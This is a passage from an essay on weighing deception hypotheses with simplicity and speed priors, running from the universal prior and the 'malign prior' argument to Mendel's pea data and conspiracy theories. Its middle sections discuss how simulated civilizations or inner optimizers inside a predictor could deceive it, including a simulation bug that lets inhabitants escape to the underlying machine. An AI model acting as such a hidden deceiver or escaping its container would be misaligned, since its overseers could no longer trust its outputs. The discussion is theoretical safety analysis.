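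This is the most serious of the four obstacles for our purposes. It leaves open the possibility that a deceiver, such as the inhabitants of a very simple universe, uses a shorter calculation than ours. But it doesn't make the parasitic demon more likely, because he always needs 60 bits more than the program he copies. There may also be short programs we don't know about that contain no deceiver, so our ignorance is not a reason to expect that the shortest program contains one.

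### A world that the prior leaves out

The universal prior contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below, but no program can compute the prior itself. A machine that used the prior perfectly could act on the results, for example by switching on a light whenever the prior makes a 0 more likely than a 1. In general, no program can compute what such a machine would do. If the machine is part of a universe, no program can compute that universe either, and the machine's prior gives the true hypothesis no weight.

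Realizability is the assumption that the prior gives the true hypothesis some weight. Demski and Garrabrant discuss how this assumption fails for AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Hutter that predicts with the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Every environment AIXI considers is computable, but AIXI is not, so none of those environments can contain AIXI.

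The limit on the prior's cumulative loss still holds, because Sterkenburg's proof doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. The mixture still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in it. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability the probabilities of hypotheses may swing back and forth forever, and that estimates of hidden variables and causes may be wrong. So the limit guarantees good forecasts of the notebook's entries, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer about whether their hidden cause is a planet or a demon.

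In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explains that lacking a correct hypothesis about one part of the data can prevent a reasoner from learning another part. For example, a reasoner with a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a record, but none about the odd-numbered bits, may fail to learn either.

For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first predicts the even-numbered bits with certainty and treats the odd-numbered ones as coin flips, so it loses 1 bit on each pair. The second gives the correct even-numbered bits a probability of only 0.7 but gives the correct odd-numbered ones 0.9, so it loses about 0.67 bits on each pair. After 100 pairs, the second hypothesis has gained about 33 bits on the first. The reasoner now trusts it almost completely and predicts the even-numbered bits worse than before.

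Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that something similar can happen to the universal prior. They apply the prior to a single record of an agent's actions and observations, so it has to predict the agent's actions too. Because the actions come from a process outside the prior's hypotheses, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case for those actions.

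Suppose an astronomer repeatedly chooses whether to press a button, and a light comes on exactly when the button is down. If the record alternates between the button and the light, every second bit copies the one before. This pattern is obvious, but Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of button presses, the prior's probability for the correct next copy does not converge to 1. The product of the probabilities it gives to the light's correct behaviour shrinks to zero as the record grows.

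The failure disappears if we rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to 1, as Solomonoff preferred. If a program can compute certain bits from the ones before them, the rescaled predictor learns to predict those bits, whatever the other bits are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to rules that involve chance, but the question is open. They also note that their bad sequences are worst cases, which a real agent might never produce.

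A different solution is to enlarge the set of hypotheses. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no program can settle. An ordinary oracle can answer questions only about machines weaker than those that consult it. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a reflective oracle, which can also answer questions about machines that use the oracle itself. It answers at random in cases that would otherwise be paradoxical.

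Suppose the lamp queries the oracle about whether the lamp is more likely to be on than off, then turns off if the answer is yes and on if the answer is no. If the oracle gives each answer with probability one half, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so neither answer is wrong.

Wyeth and Hutter think agents that use reflective oracles are an excellent approach to embeddedness. Such an agent can give weight to worlds that contain agents like itself, and a program can approach the answers of at least one reflective oracle in the limit. The serious drawback is that the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

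*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops an alternative to reflective oracles for worlds with several reasoners. For Alice to learn to predict Bob, her hypotheses must include how Bob actually behaves. If that hypothesis is missing, adding it would change her predictions and so her behaviour, which Bob's hypotheses might then no longer include. Adding her new behaviour to his hypotheses would change his behaviour in turn. Both sets of hypotheses therefore have to be complete from the start, with each already containing the reasoners who use it.

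Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor with this property exists, and call it the Reflective Universal Inductor. Its hypotheses include all computable universes and universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. It predicts its user's own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities.

The fourth obstacle is therefore the weakest in principle, because a different prior can remove it. It may not arise in our universe, since people and their computers use only approximations, which a program might be able to simulate. But even if a predictor converges on the right forecasts, this doesn't show whether its observations come from the planet or from a demon who copies it forever.

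### What the astronomer can check

Despite these limits, the astronomer can simulate part of the world. A laptop can calculate Jupiter's positions years ahead because they depend mainly on a few masses, positions and speeds. The calculation can leave out nearly everything else, including the laptop.

The astronomer can also try to compress the notebook. Fewer than one in 2^9,499 of the possible notebooks can be produced by a program of 500 bits or fewer, so finding a 500-bit program all but rules out pure noise and the unspecific deceiver. This holds even without a proof that the program is the shortest.

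Independent measurements can test for deceivers with limited reach. Suppose a demon controls only the astronomer's telescope, and a distant observatory has a separate 10,000-bit notebook. The planet program can predict both notebooks if we add the second observatory's location, which might take another 30 bits. The hypothesis that the demon controls one telescope doesn't explain the second notebook, so we might have to add up to 10,000 bits to describe it. The demon hypothesis remains viable only if he controls both observatories. Each new kind of measurement rules out more of the limited deceivers, until the only ones left are those who control everything anyone might measure.

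Wolpert points out that if a program can compute everything we could measure, no experiment can rule out that we are the output of a program. People inside a self-simulation also couldn't find out by experiment which level they were on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) adds that the regress of simulations within simulations constrains people who want to simulate their own universe, but that nothing prevents someone outside from simulating a universe that behaves like ours.

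An observer in a real solar system would be just as unable as a deceived one to simulate the whole universe, predict every device or prove that a program is the shortest. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and learning about these limits does not change the odds against the parasitic demon.

We also cannot treat all possible universes as equally likely and count how many are simulations. Wolpert notes that there are infinitely many computable universes, so no distribution can give them all the same positive probability.

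### Finding one's own brain

Solipsism is different because an observer inside the universe can find evidence against it. A solipsist who took the simplicity prior at face value should expect a nearly empty world, since an empty world takes very few bits to describe. The laws of physics seem to take at least tens of bits, and perhaps hundreds. That is surprising if the world only has to supply one person with experiences, but less so if it has to be complicated enough to produce its observers, since even the simplest program for an observer may be long.

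The laws also don't single out the solipsist's point of view, since they apply in the same way on Jupiter as in the solipsist's living room. And the solipsist can find a brain in this supposedly external world that appears to contain a copy of the solipsist's own mind. An embedded observer should expect to find something of this kind, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if solipsism were true.

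Suppose a scanner reports which of two pictures a person is looking at, and it matches the person's experience in all 100 trials. A law of experience that treats scanner readings and pictures as unrelated makes these matches a coincidence and incurs a penalty of 100 bits. A law that connects them has to include some account of how the brain works, and the more such matches people find, the more of the ordinary world the law has to include.

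The argument succeeds against solipsists who hoped to get a shorter program by leaving out the world, which was their main reason for appealing to simplicity. It doesn't defeat a solipsist who uses the ordinary program but denies that the bodies in it are real, since that program predicts the same brain and the same scanner readings.

### Starting from the observer

In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) accepts the solipsist's starting point and tries to derive the appearance of an external world from it. The theory begins with an observer state, a finite string of 0s and 1s that contains everything the observer remembers and currently observes. It assumes no planets, space or laws of nature. Its one postulate is that universal induction determines what the observer will see next. An observer in state x is likely to move to state y when y is easy to describe given x.

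These chances are not the observer's beliefs. In Müller's example, an insect crawling across the edge of a table has a high chance of soon experiencing a fall, even though it is too simple to believe anything about falling.

Müller proves from this postulate that, in the long run, observers will probably see what they would see in an external world with simple, computable laws that may involve chance. Past regularities make regular continuations easier to describe, so patterns tend to persist. Under further conditions, different observers also come to agree about what happens, although Müller allows for extreme cases in which the agreement breaks down.

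Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) replaces the question of what is true of the world with the question of what one should expect to experience next. Both programs give the same answer to the second question, so if we accept this theory, there is no choice to make between the planet and the parasitic demon. The theory does have implications for some other sceptical hypotheses. It implies that nobody should bet on being a brain produced by a random fluctuation, however many such brains there are, and that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the experiences of the people in it.

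Müller argues that we should trust such predictions because the theory also predicts the lawlike world we observe, which standard physics assumes. That would count in its favour if the postulate were simpler than the laws it replaces. But the theory doesn't predict which laws we should find, so an astronomer still needs the 500-bit program to predict Jupiter. Other people also can't check its most unusual predictions. If a dying patient has their brain scanned and then wakes up in a simulation, only the patient finds out. The doctors see a computer running a program, which they would have expected without the theory.

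## Adding a charge for computing time

The hypothesis of deceivers in a second universe requires an enormous amount of computing, because its program has to run that universe until life evolves in it and then run ours inside it. This doesn't reduce the program's weight under the universal prior, which depends only on length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that a program that does something 2^10 times can be shorter than one that does it 2^9 − 1 times, because 2^10 is easier to specify, even though it does twice the work. The obvious remedy is to penalize programs for running time as well as length.

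### Levin's measure and the speed prior

Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Each doubling of the time costs one bit. If the 500-bit planet program takes about a billion steps, or 2^30, its total cost is 530 bits. To turn this measure into a prior, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, divide each program's usual weight by its running time:

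$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, by Schmidhuber, derives the original speed prior from a method of running all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ up to i gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so an extra bit of length halves a program's time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and is given half the probability. Filan and colleagues show that this version in effect counts length twice, since a program's weight comes to about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. The parasitic demon's 60 extra bits would count as 120. The examples below use the 2016 version, which counts length once.

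Schmidhuber justifies the speed prior mainly by supposing that a "Great Programmer" computes our universe, perhaps as a by-product of a search for something else. A programmer with limited resources would use the fastest method available, and would be less likely to start a computation that needed more of those resources. Schmidhuber therefore proposes that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

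This argument is awkward to use against deceivers because it assumes that somebody's computer produces the world. If there is no such computer, it's unclear why a planet would be less likely to follow an orbit that is hard to calculate.

Another reason to charge for computing time, which doesn't depend on assuming a programmer, is that it can make prediction computable. Nobody can compute the universal prior, but Schmidhuber's later overview *The New AI* describes a computable method for approximating the speed prior's predictions to any chosen accuracy. Filan and colleagues prove that their version also predicts well. If a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. But computing their prior can take doubly exponential time, so it is still only a theoretical ideal.

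Charging for time also weakens one of the obstacles facing an embedded observer, that no general method can rule out a deception with a shorter program than the planet's. Under Kt, any program whose length and time charge total 530 bits or less must print the notebook by the end of phase 530. Running every phase to that point takes about 2^531 steps, or 10^160, so the search is finite, though nobody could finish it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most "conservative" of the three priors it compares, because it treats the best compression found so far as essentially final.

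### What a slow simulation costs

Suppose that simulating our universe inside another one takes 10^30 times as many steps as running ours directly. The charge is log2(10^30), or about 100 bits, which is about what it takes to store a dozen letters of text.

We can add the charge for computing time to the earlier comparison between the ordinary hypothesis and the hypothesis of deceivers from a second universe. As before, the deceivers need 33 bits to pick out their victim, and the lengths of the second universe's program and the ordinary pointer are uncertain.

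| Second universe | Ordinary pointer | Counting length only | With 100 bits for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 175 bits | Deception shorter by 14 | Ordinary cheaper by 86 |
| 128 bits | 328 bits | Deception shorter by 167 | Deception cheaper by 67 |
| 8,000 bits | 328 bits | Ordinary shorter by 7,705 | Ordinary cheaper by 7,805 |

The charge changes the answer only in the first row. It would change the answer in the second only if the simulation were about 10^50 times slower. So a logarithmic charge decides between the two programs when their lengths are within about a hundred bits of each other, and our estimates of those lengths are uncertain by much more than that.

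Computing time matters even less for the parasitic demon who watches over one notebook. If relaying the entries doubles the running time, he needs 61 extra bits instead of 60.

The odds against the demon can now change over time, which they never did under the universal prior. Suppose he is inefficient and recalculates Jupiter's whole path from the first night before showing each new entry. After 10,000 nights he has done about 5,000 times as much work as the planet program, which adds about 12 bits to the odds against him, and the figure keeps growing. Schmidhuber proves that a program whose running time grows faster than a rival's eventually loses its whole share of the weight. But this growth isn't evidence in the usual sense, because an astronomer who really was the victim of an inefficient demon would see the same entries and calculate the same growing odds against the demon.

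Nesting doesn't have to produce a growing slowdown. Schmidhuber considers an observer in a computed universe who builds a machine to run all universes by the same phased method. If computing the nth moment of the observer's universe takes time at most proportional to n, the inner simulation can be slower than the outer one by only a constant factor. If that factor is 10^30, each layer of simulation adds another 100 bits, however long the notebook gets.

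The charge also depends on the machine. Filan and colleagues assume only that their universal machine can simulate any other with polynomial overhead. If a computation takes n steps on one machine and n² on another, a charge of 100 bits on the first becomes 200 on the second.

### What the charge does to the ordinary universe

A charge for computing time also penalises honest programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The program that simulates the whole universe is probably the shortest, as in Steiner's comparison with the Earth, but a charge for time favours the one that simulates only the immediate surroundings.

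If the work is proportional to volume, computing only a room of 40 cubic metres takes 10^79 times fewer steps than computing the observable universe, which has a volume of 4 × 10^80 cubic metres. This saves 262 bits, which is too little to offset the length of a program that has to list every atom in the room. But a deceiver could calculate distant galaxies only roughly and fill in the details when somebody looks. If the rules for doing this take fewer than 262 bits, the speed prior favours this simulation over a real universe, so the charge meant to exclude simulated worlds would make one kind of simulated world more probable.

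The inhabitants of a second universe could save time in the same way, since they need to calculate only what their victim's camera will record. Their program might even run faster than one that computes every galaxy in full, and the charge would then penalize the ordinary hypothesis more than the hypothesis of deception.

Quantum mechanics makes the problem worse. With known general methods, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle doubles the time, a thousand particles add a thousand bits to the charge. Such a charge would make a fully quantum-mechanical universe vastly less probable than one that only approximates quantum behaviour.

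Schmidhuber treats this consequence as a prediction. In a piece for Serious Science, he says that large-scale quantum computation "is not going to work well". He also suspects that a short algorithm lies behind apparent randomness, such as the timing of radioactive decay, and predicts that this algorithm is fast. Finally, he predicts that the chance of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is generally at most 2^-n.

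The prediction about quantum computers is the easiest to test, and so far the evidence is against it. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes experiments that can help validate quantum processors on problems that are hard for classical computers. These results don't yet refute a claim about large-scale machines. A defender of the speed prior could also switch to measuring time on a quantum computer, which would remove both the prediction and the penalty on a quantum universe.

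### Whether deceivers can out-compute the predictor that contains them

Computing time also matters to the deceivers, because they have to work out what their victim's predictor will do, and that predictor is running the program they live in.

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks this defeats the malign-prior argument. The inhabitants must look for victims who use some computable substitute for the universal prior. Suppose they simulate our universe and find someone with such a predictor. One of the many programs it runs is the program for the inhabitants' own universe, so their simulation contains a copy of themselves simulating us, and so on. Each level also has to compute irrelevant galaxies and all the predictor's other programs, so the copy runs far behind the original. By the time the inhabitants see the predictor read a message from their world, it is far too late for them to write it.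 Wolpert's proof that a self-simulation always finishes late has the same consequence.

A practical predictor would also have to favour fast programs, because its users can't wait for entire universes to run. The program for the inhabitants' universe is short but slow, so such a predictor would give it little weight. According to nostalgebraist, the inhabitants therefore can't influence something like a speed prior, although they can calculate what it will do. They can influence the universal prior, but without being able to calculate what it will do. More generally, if one program could work out the result of the predictor's whole search, we could delete all the others and use that one.

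One commenter replied that the inhabitants don't need to reproduce the search. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess which signals of competence the government will look for, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, a deceiver needs only an algorithm that uses less computation than the predictor's. The commenter conceded that no such algorithm exists if the predictor is already as efficient as possible, but few real algorithms are. This seems a good answer to the general claim, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants of a slow universe could find a shortcut that saves enough computation to offset the computation needed to run that universe.

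Some programs might let the simulated people avoid the slowdown. Cohen designed a predictor and, in a discussion of it, argued that an algorithm run by people in a simulated world must be slower than the same algorithm run directly. Another participant suggested a program whose simulated physics contains a bug, of the kind hackers exploit, that lets the inhabitants run their own code directly on the underlying machine. Such a program would be barely longer and would have no slowdown once the inhabitants used the bug, although not every universal machine allows this.

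### Worlds with an oracle

Steiner avoids the endless loop by having the inhabitants target people in universes that a program could compute except for an oracle that gives exact answers from the universal prior. The inhabitants simulate such a universe only until somebody is about to consult the oracle for the first time. An ordinary program can do this because nothing in the universe has yet depended on the oracle's answers. The inhabitants note which observations the person is about to enter, then write those observations in their own world, followed by the continuation they want the person to believe.

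After the first answer, they may no longer be able to predict what happens. They can still simulate the aftermath of every possible answer, but their hypothesis then needs one extra bit to identify the right aftermath for each bit the oracle has given. If the oracle has given 1,000 bits, that adds about 1,000 bits. No other program can generally predict those bits either, so the ordinary hypothesis becomes longer by the same amount.

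This works against nostalgebraist's loop because the inhabitants never have to simulate themselves. But it assumes that the victim has an oracle that doesn't charge for computing time. Steiner says such deceivers have no interest in people without one, who include the astronomer and everyone else we know of.

### Approximations within approximations

If the victim has only an approximation of the universal prior, the inhabitants might still treat it as exact and accept a small error. nostalgebraist doubts the error would stay small. The approximate predictor runs programs whose inhabitants reason about a coarser approximation, which contains a still coarser one, and so on. If each level has a thousandth of the computing time of the level above, the tenth level down has only 10^-30 of the original. The outcome at the top level depends on the whole series, and nobody has shown what that outcome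 would be.

nostalgebraist compares this to air flowing around an aeroplane wing. The air's viscosity is so small that one might leave it out, but it creates a thin layer next to the wing that changes the forces on the whole aircraft.

The commenter who had given the example of the experts answered with a chess program. To choose a move, the program has to model an opponent who is modeling the program's own replies, and so on. It can play quite well even if it treats the moves at the deepest levels as random, so coarse models of distant levels are sometimes good enough. It is unknown whether deceivers are more like the chess program or the wing.

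Reflective oracles can model the loop exactly. But another participant objected that if the inhabitants' message depends on the oracle's answer, the only consistent result may be random noise, as with the lamp that does the opposite of what the oracle says. The reply was that the message needn't be random. If only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent with the oracle's answers, knowing this narrows the choice by 99 bits. Both sides agreed that the question needs a formal model, which neither had.

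### Deceivers whom nobody has to simulate

A charge for time may also fail because a fast program can contain a slow one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports Evan Hubinger's argument about a program that sorts data by first searching for a neural network to do the sorting. Finding a faster network could add more time to the search than the network would save. The fastest program overall might therefore use a network that wastes time, and the network could use that time for deception.

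Kosoy thinks the problem can also arise under speed priors, because it doesn't require running the deceivers' universe. A clever enough reasoner could work out in general terms which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations would want to simulate. The time charge would then apply only to this reasoning, which might take little computation. The charge also doesn't remove the bridge rule, which Kosoy considers the source of the problem.

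Steiner disagrees about how much such reasoning could achieve. The inhabitants of a simple universe need not have simple desires, and Steiner argues that it would be hard to work out what they want from us without running their program. If that is right, a predictor without enough computing time to run the program could not easily predict what the deceivers would show it. Nobody has established how much a reasoner could infer about them with less computation.

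## Weighing an ordinary conspiracy

A human deceiver takes far fewer bits to describe than a demon or a civilization in a second universe, because any good program for our world already produces people who lie. To describe a clerk altering a ledger, we need only specify which clerk and which ledger.

The relevant quantity is conditional complexity. If W is a program for the ordinary world and D is a deception that takes place in it, K(D|W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it can consult W for free. Up to a small correction,

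$$K(W, D) \approx K(W) + K(D\mid W)$$

The ordinary hypothesis and the deception hypothesis both contain W, so its length cancels when we compare them. Only K(D|W), the number of bits needed to describe the deception given W, counts against the deception. W also makes some deceptions more probable than others. If W implies that people falsify one ledger in a thousand, describing a falsified ledger takes about 10 extra bits. Describing the demon took 60 because nothing in the program for the planet resembles him.

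This helps with a long-running argument on internet forums about whether "God did it" is a simple explanation. Some participants say that a physical theory uses a short mathematical model, while "God did it" relies on the human idea of an agent, which is complicated even though the words are short. Others reply that nobody can check whether the universal prior gives more weight to mathematical explanations than to psychological ones, and that explanations in terms of agents have worked well throughout history. Defenders of the physical theory answer that they can write the theory in formal logic and measure its length.

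Explanations that involve agents have mostly worked well for events involving people, who are already in the world model. "A burglar took the vase" needs no theory of how minds work. An explanation of why there is a universe at all has no existing world model to use, so it must fully describe any mind it mentions. A god who intervenes in the present world is an intermediate case, because the description could reuse human motives but would still have to specify how a mind without a body moves things.

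### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brünn, grew about 29,000 pea plants between 1856 and 1863 and discovered the basic laws of heredity. When he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones and let the hybrids fertilize themselves, about three-quarters of the resulting seeds were round. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled. An exact 3 to 1 ratio would have given 5,493 and 1,831.

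Chance should make such counts miss the exact ratio by a predictable amount. The statistician R. A. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, found that Mendel's counts missed by too little. Fisher measured the misses with chi-squared, which averages 1 per independent comparison if only chance causes them. Mendel's data contained 84 such comparisons, so the total should have been about 84, but it was only 41.6. Fisher put the probability of a fit at least that close at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000.

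Fisher concluded that somebody had falsified the data of most of Mendel's experiments, and suggested that Mendel "was deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected". This would be a small deception in a world that is otherwise as it seems, and Mendel's laws would still be true.

It is tempting to turn 2 in 100,000 into 15.6 bits of evidence for the assistant. But that figure is the probability of a fit this close or closer if the counting was honest. A likelihood ratio also needs the probability of the actual counts if somebody altered them. Suppose the assistant shrank every deviation from the expected ratio by the same proportion. The proportion that fits best leaves each deviation at about 70 percent of its honest size. If we treat the comparisons as independent and the deviations as following a bell curve, the gain in likelihood over honest counting is

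$$\frac{84}{2\ln 2}\,\bigl(r - 1 - \ln r\bigr) \approx 12 \text{ bits}, \qquad r = \frac{41.6}{84}$$

We then subtract the bits needed to describe the assistant's deception. If people altered one such record in 250, which is only a guess, describing the alteration takes 8 bits. We allow 2 more bits for how strongly the assistant shrank the deviations. This leaves deception with a 2-bit advantage, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of deception by the assistant over honest counting. If people altered only one record in 4,000, the odds would be 4 to 1 against it.

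Mendel's defenders often argue about this rate. The anniversary essay *MENDEL* points out that his contemporaries universally regarded him as honest and that he seems to have asked other scientists to check his work. These facts are a good reason to lower the prior probability that Mendel cheated, but a weaker reason to lower the probability that an unknown assistant did.

### Explanations without a forger

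Unconscious bias is another possibility besides honest counting and forgery. As a student in 1911, Fisher suggested that Mendel might have unknowingly placed doubtful plants on the side that favoured the theory. By 1936 he thought this couldn't explain the whole pattern, because the results also fit the theory too closely in experiments that classified whole plants, where there was less room for doubt than with a misshapen seed.

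Peas might also vary less than coin flips do. According to the review article *Mendel*, one researcher tested this with pea data published since 1927 and ruled out an unusual form of cell division as the cause. Leading pea geneticists still disagree about whether Mendel's data are too good, according to the same review.

Pires and Branco propose that Mendel repeated some of the experiments that came out badly and reported only the better result. In their model, he repeats an experiment whenever a deviation that large would have a probability below some threshold, and the best-fitting threshold is about 0.2. Of the probabilities they list for all 84 comparisons, only five are below 0.2 and none is below 0.1. Honest and complete reporting would give about 17 below 0.2 and about eight below 0.1. If we apply their formula to the 84 values, the gain in likelihood is again about 12 bits.

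Selective repetition therefore fits the data about as well as forgery does, and the choice between them depends on how common each is. Suppose one experimenter in 16 repeated experiments selectively, which adds 4 bits, and stating the threshold takes another 2.

| Explanation | Extra description | Likelihood gained | Odds relative to honest, complete reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, complete reporting | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
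| An assistant shrank the deviations | 10 | 12 | 4 to 1 in favour |
| Mendel repeated bad results and kept the better one | 6 | 12 | 64 to 1 in favour |

Mendel's paper gives this explanation some support. He wrote that he repeated one trial because its result, 60 to 40, was the furthest from what he expected, and that he got 65 to 35 the second time. He also mentioned further experiments without giving their numbers. However, he reported both results of the repeated trial, contrary to the model's assumption.

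### The plants that Mendel should have misclassified

Fisher had a separate argument that favours the assistant. Mendel tested whether a plant carried a hidden recessive trait by growing ten of its offspring and looking for the trait in them. Each offspring of a carrier has a three-quarters chance of not showing it, so about 5.6 percent of carriers have ten offspring that all look normal, and Mendel would have classified those carriers as pure. He expected two carriers for every pure plant, but with this error he should have counted only about 1.7.

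Of 1,073 plants, Mendel classified 353 as pure. His theory predicted 358, and Fisher's corrected ratio predicts 398. Fisher calculated that a deviation this large towards Mendel's prediction would happen once in 444 trials. The count of 353 is about 55 times as probable under Mendel's ratio as under the corrected one, which is nearly 6 bits of evidence that somebody was aiming for the wrong ratio. Repeating disappointing trials would also move the count towards Mendel's prediction, but not as far. This evidence could therefore make forgery roughly as probable as selective repetition.

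Ellis, Hofer and colleagues reply in *Mendel's pea crosses* (2019) that Fisher's ratio applies only if Mendel grew exactly ten offspring per plant. Mendel stated this number for 600 of the plants but not for the other 473. The 473 were from an experiment on flower colour, which also shows as pigment where a seedling's leaves join the stem, so he could have checked many more than ten offspring per plant without growing them to maturity. If he did, only about 2 of the 6 bits remain.

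Ellis and colleagues also argue that some experiments may have used the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have added up their results as if they were independent. This would weaken the evidence, though it's hard to say by how much. Their claim that the total is normal is less convincing, because it depends on including four plants that Mendel chose from some 500 as examples of extreme variation, such as one with 43 round seeds and only 2 wrinkled ones. With these plants, the total for 88 comparisons is between 86 and 91, almost exactly what chance predicts, but the four plants alone contribute about 41. The other 84 comparisons still add up to little more than half of what chance predicts.

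The statistician A. W. F. Edwards, whom Ellis and colleagues quote, compared Mendel to a gambler who is lucky day after day. Some suspicion seems reasonable, but a gambler who quietly leaves out some of his losses would have the same record as one who cheats. These figures give no odds comparable to an astronomer's 2^60 to 1 against a demon. The probability that somebody deceived Mendel depends on a few bits that historians could reasonably dispute.

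### Adding conspirators

Now suppose someone makes the bolder claim that the 3 to 1 ratio is an invention. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries in Holland, Carl Correns in Germany and Erich von Tschermak in Austria, independently rediscovered Mendel's laws. A defender of the theory has to add all three to the plot. If one botanist in 250 would join, each adds 8 bits, so the theory now needs 32 bits for its four forgers. Twenty later breeders who find the same ratio add another 160 bits.

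The defender might say only that some botanists may have joined the conspiracy, without naming them. This doesn't save any bits, just as leaving the details to a random tape didn't in the demon's case. Each confirmation lowers the likelihood by 8 bits, the same number that naming the botanist would have added to the program.

Conspirators who recruit one another may take fewer bits to describe than independent liars. A single rule that everybody who counts peas joins the plot might take 40 bits, however many people count them. But the world model contains few organizations that could recruit every gardener and schoolteacher, so the rule also has to describe how the plot finds them and keeps them quiet. Once the rule covers everyone, the theory becomes another deception hypothesis that makes all the same predictions as the ordinary one.

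### Whether a hidden plot explains anything

In *Conspiracy Theories*, the physicist David Deutsch (2003) objects to political theories of this kind. A large plot needs many dupes, people who work for its stated purpose without knowing the real one. The conspirators have to behave in public exactly as the dupes do. Every supporter of a policy could therefore be sincere, and we would observe the same things. Deutsch concludes that the theory "explains exactly nothing" while making the world more complicated.

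He also shows how the number of hidden events grows. As a small child, the humorist George Mikes believed that nobody could read and that adults were only pretending in order to laugh at him. For that to be true, the adults would have had to agree on a story for each book, memorize it, and pretend to be annoyed when they left a shopping list at home. A plot that lasts for generations requires even more. If manufacturers are suppressing an everlasting light bulb, somebody must tell each promising young executive the secret and deal with those who are horrified by it.

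Deutsch is right that observations can't support a conspiracy hypothesis that predicts exactly what we would see if everyone were sincere. But the hypothesis can have a substantial prior probability if a few people with an ordinary motive could have carried out the plot. Deutsch grants that courts prove criminal conspiracies every day, and reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for the irrational ones. His argument is strongest against plots so large that the hidden recruitment, payments and pretences take many bits to describe.

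### Protecting a belief by changing another

Believers often respond to contrary evidence by revising some other belief. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, argue that this can be rational. Let h be the central belief and a an auxiliary one, such as that a certain source is trustworthy. Suppose the evidence e matters only because it shows that h and a can't both be true. Then

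$$P(h\mid e) = \frac{1 - P(a\mid h)}{1 - P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. The evidence multiplies the odds on h by 1 − P(a|h), so a rescue lowers the log-odds on h by −log2(1 − P(a|h)) bits. The drop is small if the believer already doubted a.

Poth and Dolega give Watergate as one example, in which Nixon administration officials denied any part in the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters. Suppose an observer thought a conspiracy was 80 percent likely, and that if there was one, the officials had a 30 percent chance of admitting it. After the denial, the observer's belief in a conspiracy should fall only to about 74 percent.

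Their contrasting example is the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph shows Gates receiving the vaccine, but a believer may answer that he bribed a nurse to inject salt water. If the believer also started out 80 percent confident in the plot but had 99 percent trust in health workers, that confidence should fall to about 4 percent. The numbers in both cases are illustrative, but the same method of updating produces very different results.

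Poth and Dolega call these two kinds of rescue "glorious" and "desperate", terms they borrow from the philosopher Michael Strevens. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. The suspicion of a cover-up at Watergate similarly led to new evidence, the tapes of Nixon's conversations. No comparable evidence has supported the story about the nurse.

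This agrees with the arithmetic for the botanists. A rescue can't raise the odds on h, because 1 − P(a|h) is never more than 1. A theory that needs one rescue after another keeps losing bits unless it also predicts something its rivals don't. But Poth and Dolega's formula doesn't supply the starting probabilities, and somebody who starts out nearly certain of h can defend it for a long time without breaking any rule of probability. A world model that includes how often people conspire gives us at least a rough way to criticize those starting probabilities.

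Poth and Dolega also discuss the philosopher Brian Keeley, who wrote in 1999 that believers can treat all potentially falsifying evidence as support or, at worst, as neutral. Sometimes this is reasonable, since real conspirators do issue false denials. But a denial can count as evidence for a plot only if the absence of a denial would have counted against it. A believer who would have become more confident whether or not there was a denial should already have been more confident.

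None of this lets us dismiss conspiracies as a class. Poth and Dolega report M R. X. Dentith's view that a conspiracy theory is sometimes the best explanation of what happened. Measuring description length given a world model supports judging each case separately. A rule that added 60 bits to every alleged conspiracy would have kept an investigator from believing in Watergate until the evidence was overwhelming. A rule that added only 8 bits, whatever the conspiracy's size, would give a plot among all the world's botanists the same penalty as one dishonest assistant.

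### How long a secret lasts

The number of conspirators also affects the likelihood, because each of them might talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this by giving every conspirator the same small probability p of exposing the plot in any year. With N conspirators, the probability that the plot has failed by year t is

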